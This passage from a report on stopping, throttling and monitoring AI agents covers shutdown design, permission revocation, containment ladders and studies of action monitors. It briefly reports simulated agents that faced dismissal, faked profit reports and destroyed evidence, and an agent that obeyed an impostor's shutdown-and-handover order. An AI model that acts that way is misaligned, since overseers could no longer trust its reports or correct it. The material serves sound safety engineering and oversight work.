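The operator is always correcting the excess that existed τ minutes ago, so the correction is too weak while the excess grows and too strong once it shrinks. The overly strong correction pushes activity below the intended level, and the operator must then correct in the other direction. If the delay is long enough, each swing is larger than the one before.

Without a delay, any correction stronger than the growth (k above g) works. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025) show in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* that no value of k works once the delay τ reaches 1/g. The excess doubles every ln(2)/g, so the delay must be shorter than about 1.44 doubling times, or just over 14 minutes for something that doubles every 10 minutes.

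A correction can work with a delay that long only if it is barely stronger than the growth. If k is twice g, the longest workable delay falls to about 8.7 minutes, and it keeps falling as k rises. An operator who sees the first adjustment fail and doubles the next one may therefore make a slow correction unstable.

Kunisch and Rodrigues compensate for the delay by basing each correction on a forecast of the system's state when the correction will take effect. This requires a good model of the system. The method would probably work for a queue of routine jobs, and less well for an agent that changes its behaviour when somebody throttles it.

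The limit applies to repeated, proportional correction. A single halt that ends all activity doesn't have to match the size of the excess, so it can't set off these swings, however late it comes. Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled*, found a similar contrast in a model of the first outbreaks. One strong, early lockdown could suppress the epidemic, but continually adjusting restrictions to the daily test reports was not feasible if each infected person infected significantly more than one other, because the reports came too late.

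Lockdowns that worked looked like failures at first because reported cases kept rising. In Casella's model, reported active cases peaked at 8 times their level at the start of lockdown in Italy and 10 times in France. These multiples are rough, since he tuned the model by hand and made no detailed error analysis. An operator who halts an AI system can expect a similar lag while late reports arrive and activity already under way winds down. The operator should allow for this lag before deciding that the halt has failed and taking a harsher step.

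### Reasons to leave a system running

The main argument against intervening is that a halt can itself do harm. An agent stopped between debiting one account and crediting another leaves the money in neither. A clean stop also has to close each task still open as the system winds down, as Perez notes. This is a good reason to wait if stopping midway would be worse than finishing and the finish is near, as it is for pilots who have passed the speed at which they can safely abandon a take-off. It justifies letting the agent finish its current operation, but not begin another. The FAA's 2019 order made the same distinction when it let 737 MAX aircraft already in the air fly on to their next planned landing but not take off again.

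A halt can also destroy evidence, such as the contents of an agent's working memory, that investigators need to find out what the agent did and whether others are involved. That is a reason to wait only if the evidence exists nowhere else, nobody can copy it first, and the system is not destroying it. A system can destroy evidence itself, as in a simulation Perez cites, where financial agents facing dismissal faked profit reports and overwrote the raw data. Isolation is often better than a halt, since it can cut the agent off from its targets while leaving its memory intact. Evidence that wouldn't change anyone's actions is not worth waiting for, unless it would help with repairs or with the next incident.

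Overcorrection is a danger when the system is probably working well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) attached a critic model to several agents. When the critic predicted failure, it either undid the agent's last action or warned the agent. The critic rated a failing run as riskier than a successful one about 94% of the time. Yet on a set of research questions, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to 38.5% at best, and another's was unchanged at best.

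The researchers explain this with a version of the action threshold. If r is the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues and d the share of successful runs that it spoils, intervening helps only if

p > d / (r + d),

where p is the share of runs that would fail without it. In a pilot on ALFWorld, r was about 12% and d about 56%, which puts the threshold at 82%. The agent was failing 89% of the time, so the rule predicted a small benefit. In the full test, the best version of the intervention raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. These interventions let the agent carry on afterwards, so the results are better evidence about mid-task correction than about halts. Human repairs can go wrong in the same way, as when engineers at the trading firm Knight Capital made its losses worse in 2012 by removing the wrong code.

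The last reason is that other people may depend on the service. This reason is strongest when they have no substitute and the service is slow to restart. Some of the harm may last longer than the halt. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. According to Perez, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, deepwater permits fell sharply and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

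But C should include only the harm that the halt itself causes. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts power from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. The plants stay down for days after the halt, and the population has no backup supply. C should exclude the harm from this shortage, because the agent caused it and letting the agent run would not help the people without water.

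### Whether it is too late to bother

A halt can be worth its cost even after most of the damage is done. In the first example, 95% of the damage had happened within an hour, but the remaining $50,000 was still five times the cost of a halt. An operator who was certain by then that the agent was harmful should have stopped it, and would have had reason to do so until 99% of the damage was done.

As losses mount, p often rises because the operator becomes surer of the cause, while B falls because there is less left to save. The case for halting gets stronger or weaker depending on which changes faster.

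Even when it is too late to rescue a task, there may still be time to stop the agent. In the high-risk cases that Zhang and colleagues studied, handing over or quitting was the best choice 94% of the time. The scoring somewhat favoured quitting, because a doomed run kept incurring costs at every step, but real agents also incur costs, at least for computing time.

The claim is true when the harm curve is flat and the operator has checked that nothing else is at risk. A single payment that has already cleared may be an example. But if the agent still has the password it used, B also includes the next payment.

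## How shutdown and slowing mechanisms are built

If a system could cause harm before operators could stop it, a designer can make it possible to stop the system sooner, with a faster switch or an earlier alarm, or arrange the work so that a fault takes longer to cause harm. Engineers have long had to do both for machines, chemical plants and railways, and most of their solutions have a counterpart for AI agents.

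### Stopping in a safe state

Cutting a machine's power is often the wrong way to stop it, even though it is the quickest. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop removes the power immediately, and the machine coasts or drops to rest. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then removes the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control but leaves the power on, so that the machine can hold its position or resume quickly. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, because a machine that still has power can move again.

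Perez describes the "glide stop" that Washington metro escalators use for ordinary halts, which brings the steps gently to rest within 60 inches. An emergency stop is immediate and can injure riders.

Killing an AI agent's program mid-step is a category 0 stop, and it may leave a transfer half finished. Letting the agent complete the transfer before ending the program is a category 1 stop. Pausing the agent without revoking its passwords is a category 2 stop, which is convenient if the alarm proves false, but the agent can act again as soon as anything restarts it.

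A chemical plant needs a longer shutdown sequence because heat, pressure and half-reacted material remain after the power goes off. Engineers set the order of the steps in advance. If a measurement such as pressure crosses a threshold, a safety instrumented system (sensors, a logic unit and shutdown valves) automatically brings the plant to a defined safe state. An operator may prevent the need for this by responding to an earlier alarm, and relief valves and physical containment can limit the harm if the system fails. In a common design, a loss of power or signal also moves the process towards the safe state.

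For an agent that handles payments, a sensible order would be to block new tasks, freeze the queue of pending payments, complete or cancel the payment in progress, revoke the keys, and then end the program. If the operator ends the program first, the queue may keep releasing payments.

A safe state also has to last. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes to hold the train on their own, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. That locomotive caught fire during the night, and firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. According to Perez, regulators responded with rules on securing a train after it has stopped.

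The firefighters responded correctly to the burning engine but unknowingly removed what was holding the train. An operator could make a similar mistake by halting an agent that also does protective work, such as filtering out fraudulent orders. Someone has to take over the filtering before the halt, or the orders have to wait.

### Leaving room for the stop

Designers can also accept that a stop takes time and keep people far enough from the danger. ISO 13855, an international standard on where to place safety devices around machines, does this with the rule

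S = K × T + C.

S is the minimum distance between the safety device and the danger, K is the speed at which a person approaches, and T is the time from detection until the machine has stopped. C is an allowance for how far a hand or arm can get past the device before the device detects it.

Suppose a press takes half a second to stop after someone breaks a light beam in front of it. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in that time. With another 0.85 metres allowed for an outstretched arm, the beam must be 1.65 metres from the press. If the brake wears and the stopping time rises to 0.75 seconds, the required distance becomes 2.05 metres. The engineer can make the press safe again by repairing the brake or moving the beam.

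T includes no human decision, because the beam stops the press directly. Applying the rule to an AI agent means adding the time a person takes to decide, which may be the longest part of T. The counterpart of C is whatever the agent can do before it shows any sign of trouble.

Railways can rarely improve their brakes enough to run trains close together at high speed. Regulators can't shorten braking time, as Perez observes, but they can limit speed and require enough space between trains for them to stop in time. Signals keep trains apart by admitting one at a time to each stretch of line. Braking distance increases with the square of the speed, so a train that needs 1,000 metres to stop from 100 km/h needs about 640 from 80 km/h.

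A stopping procedure has to be adjusted when the system it stops gets faster. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, the guard of a stalled train walked back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. The 1933 rule book kept the same distances. As trains ran faster, guards would have had to walk further, and railways turned to radio, lineside telephones and a wire clip that sets the signals to danger. A company that replaces its AI agent's model with one five times as fast has the same problem, because the agent can take five times as many actions before the old procedure stops it.

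### Caps, queues and rollback

The nearest thing to a speed limit for an agent is a cap on its actions or spending. With a cap,

worst loss = permitted rate × stopping time.

An agent limited to ten payments an hour, of at most $100 each, can lose up to $2,000 if its operators need two hours to stop it. A company that can bear a loss of only $500, and can't get its stopping time below two hours, should cap the agent's total payments at $250 an hour.

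The $2,000 maximum assumes that the cap applies to every 60-minute period. If the cap instead resets on the hour, the agent can make ten payments at 12:59, ten after 1:00 and ten after 2:00, and lose up to $3,000 within two hours. A hundred agents with separate caps could each lose $2,000 in two hours, or $200,000 in total, so the operator should also cap the account they share.

A fixed budget limits the total loss even if nobody notices a problem. If the agent gets $1,500 for the whole job and must ask a person for more, it can't lose more than $1,500. A rate cap limits only how fast the agent loses money, so the loss can keep growing until someone notices and stops it.

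Neither kind of cap halts the agent, and payments the bank has already accepted will still go through. A cap also restricts only what it counts. A limit on payments does nothing about emails, and a limit on the number of files sent is little use if the first file contains all the customer records. Caps can also hold up legitimate work on busy days. After a faulty delivery, a shop's agent might need to make forty refunds in an hour. With a cap of ten, customers have to wait, or someone has to raise the cap and may forget to lower it again.

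Irreversible actions need another safeguard, because a single action can be enough to do the harm. The program that executes them can hold each one in a queue before it takes effect, which gives operators more time to stop it. In the earlier example, a fraudulent payment was due to leave 20 minutes after the first odd log entry, but stopping the system took an hour. An hour's hold would delay the payment until 80 minutes after that entry, giving the operators 20 minutes to spare.

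The queue of held payments has to freeze when someone halts the agent, or the payments will still go out. The designer must also decide what happens when the hold ends. If payments go out automatically, the hold works only while somebody is watching, and a payment queued on Friday evening will go out before Monday. If a person has to approve each payment first, nothing goes out when nobody responds, but the reviewers may not keep up. Thirty payments an hour at three minutes each take 90 minutes to review, so a single reviewer falls ten payments further behind every hour.

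Reviewers who approve one harmless request after another also tend to stop reading them. Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both told a US government consultation that this "approval fatigue" was a core vulnerability. Singapore's framework for AI agents therefore asks for human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, rather than at every step. The program that executes the agent's actions should determine which ones need approval, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may also misjudge what it can undo.

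Rollback extends the time for intervention past the action itself, to the point at which the operator can no longer reverse it. For a deleted customer record, that point comes when the last good backup is deleted. If a company keeps backups for seven days and discovers on the tenth of the month that an agent has been corrupting records since the first, it has no uncorrupted backup left.

Restoring a backup also discards whatever other people have done since it was made. Google Cloud recommends "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that the operator can reverse each group as a unit. This should preserve much of other people's work, unless somebody has already built on the agent's changes. Rollback doesn't stop the agent from repeating the damage, so operators normally have to halt the agent first. The agent should also have no permission to alter the backups.

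A company can also lengthen the available time by giving agents less to do. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies from five countries co-wrote, advises organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks. One is to drop a low-value process, which may be less risky than handing it to an agent.

### Revocation, expiring permissions and isolation

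The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents of AI systems taking unsanctioned actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace the interim advice. In a statement on such incidents, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned that detection after the fact would not be enough and called for real-time oversight and clear plans for the unexpected.

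The advice for emergencies is that operators should always be able to "pull the plug" at once. Turner writes in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that ending the agent's process may not be enough. Operators may also need to restrict the agent's network access quickly and interrupt its communication with the servers that run the model. Even then, the program around the agent may carry out instructions it has already received.

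How quickly revocation works depends on how often outside services check the agent's keys. Some services check a login once and trust the session for hours, so an open session keeps working after the operator cancels the key. The NCSC therefore counts authenticated sessions, as well as keys, as part of an agent's potential "blast radius", and recommends the shortest workable lifetime for credentials.

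The same advice is to give each agent its own identity. If ten programs share a key, cancelling it stops all ten, so the operator has good reason to hesitate. Turner also reports a recommendation to use a proxy, an intermediate program that adds the key to each request. The agent then never holds the key, and the operator can block its requests at the proxy. Revoking keys takes little effort, but it misses any key that isn't on the operator's list, and somebody has to issue new keys before work can resume.

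If permissions expire quickly enough, the operator doesn't need to cancel them. A permission that lasts ten minutes ends within ten minutes of its last renewal, even for a copy of the agent that the operator has lost track of. This is a default stop, a mechanism that stops the system unless someone acts to keep it running. Similarly, the 1898 railway rules required a driver who ran over an explosive charge and then received no further signal to treat the silence as a danger signal.

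If an agent's permission to act expires after ten minutes, an agent that takes two actions a second can still take 1,200 in that time. The protection also depends on how the permission is renewed. If a program renews it automatically, the expiry protects against a stop command that fails to arrive, but an agent that nobody suspects will keep its access indefinitely. Requiring a recent check by a monitor or a person for each renewal would also limit problems nobody has noticed yet, provided that the check can recognise them, but a monitor that crashes would then halt healthy agents.

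The main drawback is false stops. An agent with ten-minute permissions needs 144 renewals a day. If one renewal in 10,000 fails for ordinary technical reasons, a fleet of 1,000 agents will have about 14 false stops a day. Letting each agent continue until it misses two renewals in a row would reduce this to about one every two years, but a harmful agent could then run for another ten minutes. That estimate assumes the failures are independent, but if the server that issues the renewals breaks down, the whole fleet stops together.

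In an emergency, operators can isolate an agent most quickly when it has few connections to cut. The NCSC advises operators to deny network access by default and permit only the connections an agent needs. Its four-level scale of network restriction runs from unrestricted access to no external network, with the model hosted locally. At the strictest level an agent has little opportunity to affect anything outside, but no outside provider can cut off the model, so the operator must be able to switch off the hardware.

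Outside services will still finish any jobs that an isolated agent has already given them. Isolation can also fail if its boundary is badly configured. The NCSC warns that agents may find such weaknesses, and recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks. The disruption caused by isolation depends on who else uses the connection. Cutting off a whole office to stop one agent disrupts everyone there, whereas disconnecting an agent on a dedicated machine affects no one else.

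### Off-switches in AI chips

A cloud provider can stop an agent by suspending the customer's account or refusing to run the model. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that customers can move to providers in less regulated countries, and that this control doesn't cover computers on a customer's own premises. An off-switch built into the chip would stay with the chip wherever it went.

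Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across an AI chip. Each block works as a dead man's switch, shutting off a piece of logic that the chip needs unless the block has a valid authorisation. The chip sends out nonces, numbers used only once, which in such schemes prevent anyone from replaying an old authorisation. The blocks differ from one another, so defeating a few of them should not be enough to keep the chip running without authorisation.

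Withholding authorisation would stop every model on the chip once the current authorisation ran out, no matter who had started it. It would stop even copies that no operator had listed, as long as they ran on chips with the switch. It would also stop harmless work on the same chips, and it could not recall messages or orders already sent.

Petrie expects the blocks to take up very little of the chip's area, but a flaw in them could prevent legitimate use. The nonces also require about 10 kilobytes of outgoing data, which may concern the owners of data centres with no outside connection. A more serious difficulty is that new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and new AI chips take even longer to replace old ones. Ansari describes hardware enforcement as still largely theoretical, so no operator can count on it in an emergency today.

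### From throttling to termination

Most operators will have several of these mechanisms and will need to decide in what order to use them. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies and government safety institutes, contributed to a consensus document that followed an AI safety conference in Singapore in May 2026. It recommends that developers build a graded sequence from throttling and pausing, through isolation, to full termination, and that the companies deploying the agents set the thresholds in proportion to the severity of the anomaly. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework has a similar "containment ladder", which first limits how often the agent can use its tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and in critical cases applies a kill switch from which the agent cannot recover.

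Weak evidence can justify the less disruptive early steps, but a graded sequence can waste time if operators wait to see whether each step has worked before taking the next. Waiting ten minutes at each of three lower steps would delay termination by half an hour. Operators usually do better to throttle the agent at the first credible alert and decide on further steps while the throttle is in effect. If a sign is severe enough, they should go straight to termination.

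Automatic triggers can remove the human decision from such cases. Axios reports that OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". For less severe cases, operators can make sure somebody is available to decide. The NCSC suggests running early experiments during office hours and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

None of these mechanisms should need the agent's cooperation, because an operator is most likely to use them when the agent's behaviour is no longer reliable. The Singapore document therefore places shutdown controls outside the agent's own reasoning, as privileges of the surrounding system. The NCSC similarly warns against relying on prompts alone or on a model's built-in safeguards alone. The Singapore document also calls for a way to redirect an agent mid-task without ending the job. This helps correct ordinary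 mistakes, but it can't replace a stop because it works only if the agent follows the new instruction.

The Singapore recommendations draw on expert agreement and on companies' accounts of their own practice, so they are better evidence of what mechanisms developers think they should build than of how quickly those mechanisms work.

### Outages and attacks on the stopping layer

A reasonable objection to emergency stops is that they cause outages. Perez cites the train operator Greater Anglia, which recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018. These caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each on average.

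Modern trains reduce the disruption from false alarms by limiting when the alarm applies the brakes. If a passenger uses it at a platform, the brakes apply. Between stations, the train keeps moving, and the driver can choose to continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely. An alert about one AI agent can likewise pause only that agent, or freeze only its payments, while the other 999 in the fleet keep working. A false stop then reduces the fleet's output by about a thousandth while it lasts.

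People may not realise that a milder stop has worked. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a train carriage and passengers used the alarm. When they saw little or no response and couldn't open the doors, about thirteen climbed out onto the track. Staff who press a pause button and see nothing change may also resort to something more drastic, so the system should immediately confirm what it has paused.

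Local stops are not enough when agents act together or when others take over a paused agent's work. Stopping one agent also affects every program waiting for its results, and some of those programs may keep retrying until they overload another service. Fleet operators therefore still need a way to stop the whole fleet, though the critics are right that a false stop on that scale would be expensive. Staff who can handle urgent orders by hand would reduce the cost.

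Attackers may also target the shutdown mechanism itself. In 2017, investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. It was designed to reprogram the safety controllers that shut the plant down in an emergency. The investigators found it only because it accidentally made the controllers fail into their safe state, which shut the plant down. This fail-safe design kept the plant safe, but it also lets anyone who can disturb the controllers stop the plant. For a chemical reactor, an outage is usually less harmful than running without working safety controllers, but that may not be true for a system that supplies a hospital with oxygen.

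*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the question of how to protect an international off-switch that could halt AI development from human hackers, and from a misaligned AI that might use it to shut off other AI activities. Small systems are also open to misuse if they don't check who is giving the order. Perez describes a case in which a stranger took the display name of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down, delete its files and hand over its administrator rights. The agent obeyed without checking his identity any further.

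Local stops limit what an attacker can do with stolen access, since a control that pauses one agent can't halt the fleet. Graded stops allow stricter checks on the more disruptive steps. California applies a version of this to oil refineries, where any employee may recommend a shutdown but the qualified operator in charge of the unit orders it. A company running AI agents might let anyone on duty throttle or pause them, but let only a few people terminate the fleet.

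Stricter checks take time, however, and more controls mean more equipment to protect and maintain. Requiring two people to approve an emergency stop could defeat its purpose if the second person is asleep. The machinery standard ISO 13850 specifies that a single human action sets off an emergency stop. It is better to require the second approval for the restart, where a delay means lost work but gives a harmful agent no extra time.

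Operators also need to know how long their stops take. The ISO 13855 rule gives a safe distance only if the stopping time, T, is correct, and T changes as brakes wear. Operators can measure the stopping time for an AI agent by halting a harmless one without warning the staff and timing each stage until the last queued job has finished.

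## Experiments with human supervisors and AI agents

Experiments can separate stages of the stopping time that accident records usually combine. Researchers know when the problem began, so they can measure how long a person or a monitor took to notice it. Some of the most useful studies of people involve partly automated cars, which may hand control back to a driver who has been looking at a phone.

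### Seeing a hazard and responding to it

In a study that MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences described in 2019, Benjamin Wolfe and colleagues at MIT measured how long a driver has to look at the road to recognise a hazard. The 49 participants sat at a large screen with a toy wheel and pedals and watched very short dashcam clips, some of which showed an imminent collision. They pressed the brake if they had seen a hazard and the accelerator if they hadn't. The next clip was shorter after a correct answer and longer after a wrong one, so the length approached the minimum each person needed. In another test, they turned the wheel left or right to show how they would avoid the hazard.

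Drivers aged 20 to 25 needed 220 milliseconds of viewing time to detect a hazard and 388 to choose a response. Those aged 55 to 69 needed 403 and 605. These figures exclude the time needed to look up from the phone, turn the wheel and wait for the car to respond. Wolfe cites other studies in which drivers already watching the road took about 1.5 seconds to physically avoid a hazard after first detecting it.

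A University of Leeds simulator study, reported by Insurance Journal, covered the whole handover of control to the driver. Its 75 volunteers, aged 21 to 69, rode in a simulated car that kept itself in lane at 70 miles per hour. The researchers hid the road behind light or thick fog, sometimes adding quiz questions, then cleared the screen to reveal a hazard. After thick fog or a quiz, drivers spent longer scanning the scene before they looked at the centre of the road. The difference disappeared within 2 seconds and didn't affect the likelihood of a crash.

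Drivers who fixed their gaze on the hazard crashed less often than those whose eyes wandered. The researchers did not assign drivers to look steadily, so the difference may partly be because better drivers do. They concluded that a car should direct the driver's attention to the hazard as quickly as possible and give at least six seconds' warning. At 70 miles per hour, the car travels almost 190 metres in that time.

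Six seconds is about ten times the longest viewing time in the MIT study. The two figures are compatible because a person who has recognised a hazard still has to take control and respond. Supervisors of AI agents face a similar gap between noticing an alert and responding well, but they need longer to understand the problem. A driver can see at a glance that there is a moose in the road and that they need to brake or swerve, whereas a supervisor has to read the agent's log. If the agent's last ten actions take up 200 words and the supervisor reads 250 words a minute, reading them takes 48 seconds, in which time an agent that performs two actions a second will perform 96 more.

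A better alert could point to the suspicious action, as the Leeds researchers wanted the car to point out the hazard. It could also pause the agent, whereas a car on a motorway can't safely stop while its driver works out what is happening. The pause would delay the agent's work but prevent further harm while the supervisor reads.

The driving figures are probably close to a best case. Volunteers know that nobody can get hurt, which may make them calmer or less careful than on a real road. They also expect hazards, which appeared in about half the videos in the MIT collection. Someone who has watched an agent work for weeks without an incident will be less ready for one.

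### Checking each action against rules

An automatic monitor can step in after an agent has chosen an action but before the action takes effect. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing rules for such a monitor. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money, one rule checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a predefined action, or make the model re-examine its plan.

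In one experiment, an agent in a simulated household received instructions that would cause fires, electric shocks, breakages and other damage. Without the rules, it carried out between 15% and 79% of the instructions in nine of the ten hazard categories, and none in the tenth. With the rules, it carried out none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. An agent told to pour water onto a laptop could still find a mug and fill it, but the rule stopped it before it poured. Checking the rules' conditions took about a millisecond, whereas an average run lasted 9.8 seconds.

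The perfect score depends on knowing the hazards in advance, because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test. They also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write rules based on a tenth of the risky cases. These rules caught 87% of the risky programs in a separate test of coding agents. Some of the rules were too narrow, such as one that protected only the configuration files named in the examples, and others were too broad. A rule against harmful pouring banned all pouring, so the agent could no longer water a houseplant. A rule would be even less likely to catch a hazard that nobody has described.

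In the coding test, the researchers inspected the programs that their handwritten rules had flagged and let the harmless ones run. By their counts, 58 of the 333 flagged programs were harmless, or about one in six. They timed the rules but not the inspections, noting only that the delay depends on the user. The experiment therefore shows that people can tell correct alerts from false ones, but not whether they could do it while an agent kept working.

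### Predicting a violation several steps ahead

Some harmful sequences of actions contain no step that looks harmful by itself. An agent asked to share customer feedback might search a database, read customers' emails, save them to a file and send the file to the team, which would then have personal details it should never have received. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) built a monitor that tries to predict such a leak from what the agent has done so far.

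The monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. These measures have five, four and three levels, which gives 60 combinations. Twelve fixed rules sort the combinations into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. Reading sensitive data and then taking an irreversible action over the network counts as a violation. An agent that reaches this level stays there, because nobody can take back the data it has sent.

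The researchers then counted how often agents moved from one level to another in 285 recorded runs. They treated the sequence as a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next level depends only on the current one. If P is the table of these probabilities, the chance of a violation within h steps, starting from level i, is

[Pʰ] from i to violated.

Raising the table to the power h adds up every route the agent could take in h steps. Across all tasks, an agent at the mild level had a 13% chance of a violation on its next step and a 46% chance within five steps.

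These averages cover tasks with very different risks. In communication tasks, the chance of a violation within five steps was 85% from the mild level and 97% from the elevated level. In system administration and debugging, it was below 5% from any level. The monitor therefore uses a separate table for each kind of task. Before each action, it works out the level the action would lead to, looks up the chance of a violation from that level, and intervenes if it is above a threshold.

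In the model, every agent that runs forever without supervision eventually commits a violation. This follows from how the researchers set up the model, in which the records of data and tools can only rise, a violation is permanent, and every other level has some chance of leading to one. Real agents finish their tasks and stop, as Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge, so the chance of a violation during a task is more useful.

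In 72 further runs by an agent built on Claude Sonnet in a simulated environment, the monitor flagged 36 of the 38 runs that contained a violation (94.7%) and 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). With only 34 safe runs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 27%. A language model that judged each action separately caught 53% of the violations and falsely flagged 38% of the safe runs. Showing it the three most recent actions raised both rates, to 58% and 47%.

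The type of task alone may explain much of the monitor's accuracy. Across all 357 runs, agents committed a violation in every communication run and 80% of data-handling runs, but in only 3% or 4% of the technical runs. An alarm that went off at the start of every communication and data-handling run would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and interrupted 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The monitor did about as well on the test runs, so the test gives little evidence that the monitor can tell a dangerous communication task from a harmless one.

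The definition of a violation is also broad. The classifier detects that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but it doesn't check what the email said. The researchers point out that an agent that removed the personal details would still count as having leaked them. And because the monitor tracks the same three things that define a violation, the test measures how well it predicts violations of its own rules. It doesn't measure whether those rules match real leaks.

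### What 3.7 steps means in seconds

When the monitor caught a violation, it gave 3.7 steps of warning on average, and usually between two and seven. Dhodapkar and Pishori don't convert this into seconds, but the run times in the AgentSpec experiments allow a rough estimate. There, runs averaged 25.4 seconds for coding agents and 9.8 seconds for household agents. If the runs in the SafetyDrift study, which averaged 8.3 steps, took equally long, each step would last about 3.1 or 1.2 seconds, and the warning would be about 11 or 4 seconds. At two actions a second, the warning would be just under 2 seconds.

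The estimate mixes agents that used different models and did different work, so it gives only the order of magnitude. An agent that spends ten minutes compiling a program between steps would give its supervisors far more time.

A program can respond in any of these intervals. A person who receives the alert while the agent keeps running probably can't, since drivers need about six seconds to respond even to a hazard they can see at a glance. But if the monitor holds the agent's next action, the supervisor has as much time as the work allows. The main drawback is then false alarms, which interrupted about one in eight safe runs in this test.

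Holding actions also makes the early warning less valuable. The monitor works out the effect of each action before the agent takes it, so it could let the agent continue and block only the step that would complete the violation, such as sending the email. By the study's definitions, this would catch nearly every violation with few false alarms. An earlier alarm is still useful if the supervisor is hard to reach, or if stopping at the last moment would leave the work half done.

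### Early warnings for cars and household robots

A car needs room to brake, so blocking its last action is not enough. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first released as Pro2Guard, uses a Markov chain to give warnings with a lead time that can be measured in seconds. It describes each situation as a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen, and learns from recorded runs how likely each situation is to lead to another. It intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold, so a higher threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms.

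The tests covered seven dangerous driving scenarios in a simulator of Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. The longest warning was 38.66 seconds, but it came at a threshold of 0.7, where the monitor also raised the alarm on every safe run, so its alarms could not distinguish dangerous runs from safe ones. At 0.5, it still raised false alarms on 75% of the safe runs.

At a setting of 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms, though the safe runs came from only six scenarios. Warning time averaged 15.84 seconds in the best scenario and 0.01 seconds in the worst. Four scenarios averaged more than six seconds, and the other three less than one. The monitor needs about 0.1 seconds for each check, so the shortest warning would end before it could check again. The average across scenarios was about 7 seconds, which would mislead an engineer designing for the worst scenario.

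The household tests compared two ways for the monitor to respond to a predicted risk: stopping the agent permanently, or adding a warning to its instructions and letting it continue. The last column of the table shows the fall in completed tasks divided by the fall in unsafe runs.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Completions lost per unsafe run avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
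| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% | – |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 0.9 |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 0.9 |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 1.1 |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 1.3 |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 0.4 |

The warning did better on both counts than stopping at a threshold of 0.5. Stopping at 0.9 prevented most of the remaining unsafe runs, but the agent completed only about a tenth of its tasks. An operator might accept such a low completion rate for a robot that could start a fire, but hardly for one that could spill some milk.

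Interventions that let an agent continue don't always work this well. In the experiments on the intervention paradox, a critic that warned agents or undid their last action often spoiled runs that would have succeeded. One possible reason is that ProbGuard's warning specifies the safety rule, the current situation and the step that makes a violation likely, which gives the agent something to act on.

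The warning is text, though, so like any redirection, it works only if the agent follows it. The test used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, in tasks where it had no reason to ignore the warning.

### Undoing what an agent has done

Someone who is too late to block an action may still be able to reverse it. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a design in which the agent acts, a person looks at the result, and the system undoes the action if it was wrong. They argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code that would produce it. For instance, it is easier to notice that the wrong folder has disappeared than to spot the mistake in the script that deleted it.

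Some services have no undo function, so the program that runs the agent may have to create one, for example by saving a copy of an email before deleting it. For actions that nobody can reverse, Patil and colleagues propose limiting the damage in advance. A user might let the agent read emails but not send them.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, tested a stricter version with agents that repair faults in cloud services. One agent detects a fault, another diagnoses it, and a third attempts a repair of up to 20 commands. The system records the state of the service before the repair and compares its severity before and after. Severity is

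w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines,

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ reflect how much each problem matters. If the severity is no higher after the repair, the change stays. If it is higher, or the service has crashed, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the most recent.

This only works if every command can be undone, so the system refuses irreversible commands or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Only one agent may change the service at a time, because otherwise an undo could erase another agent's work.

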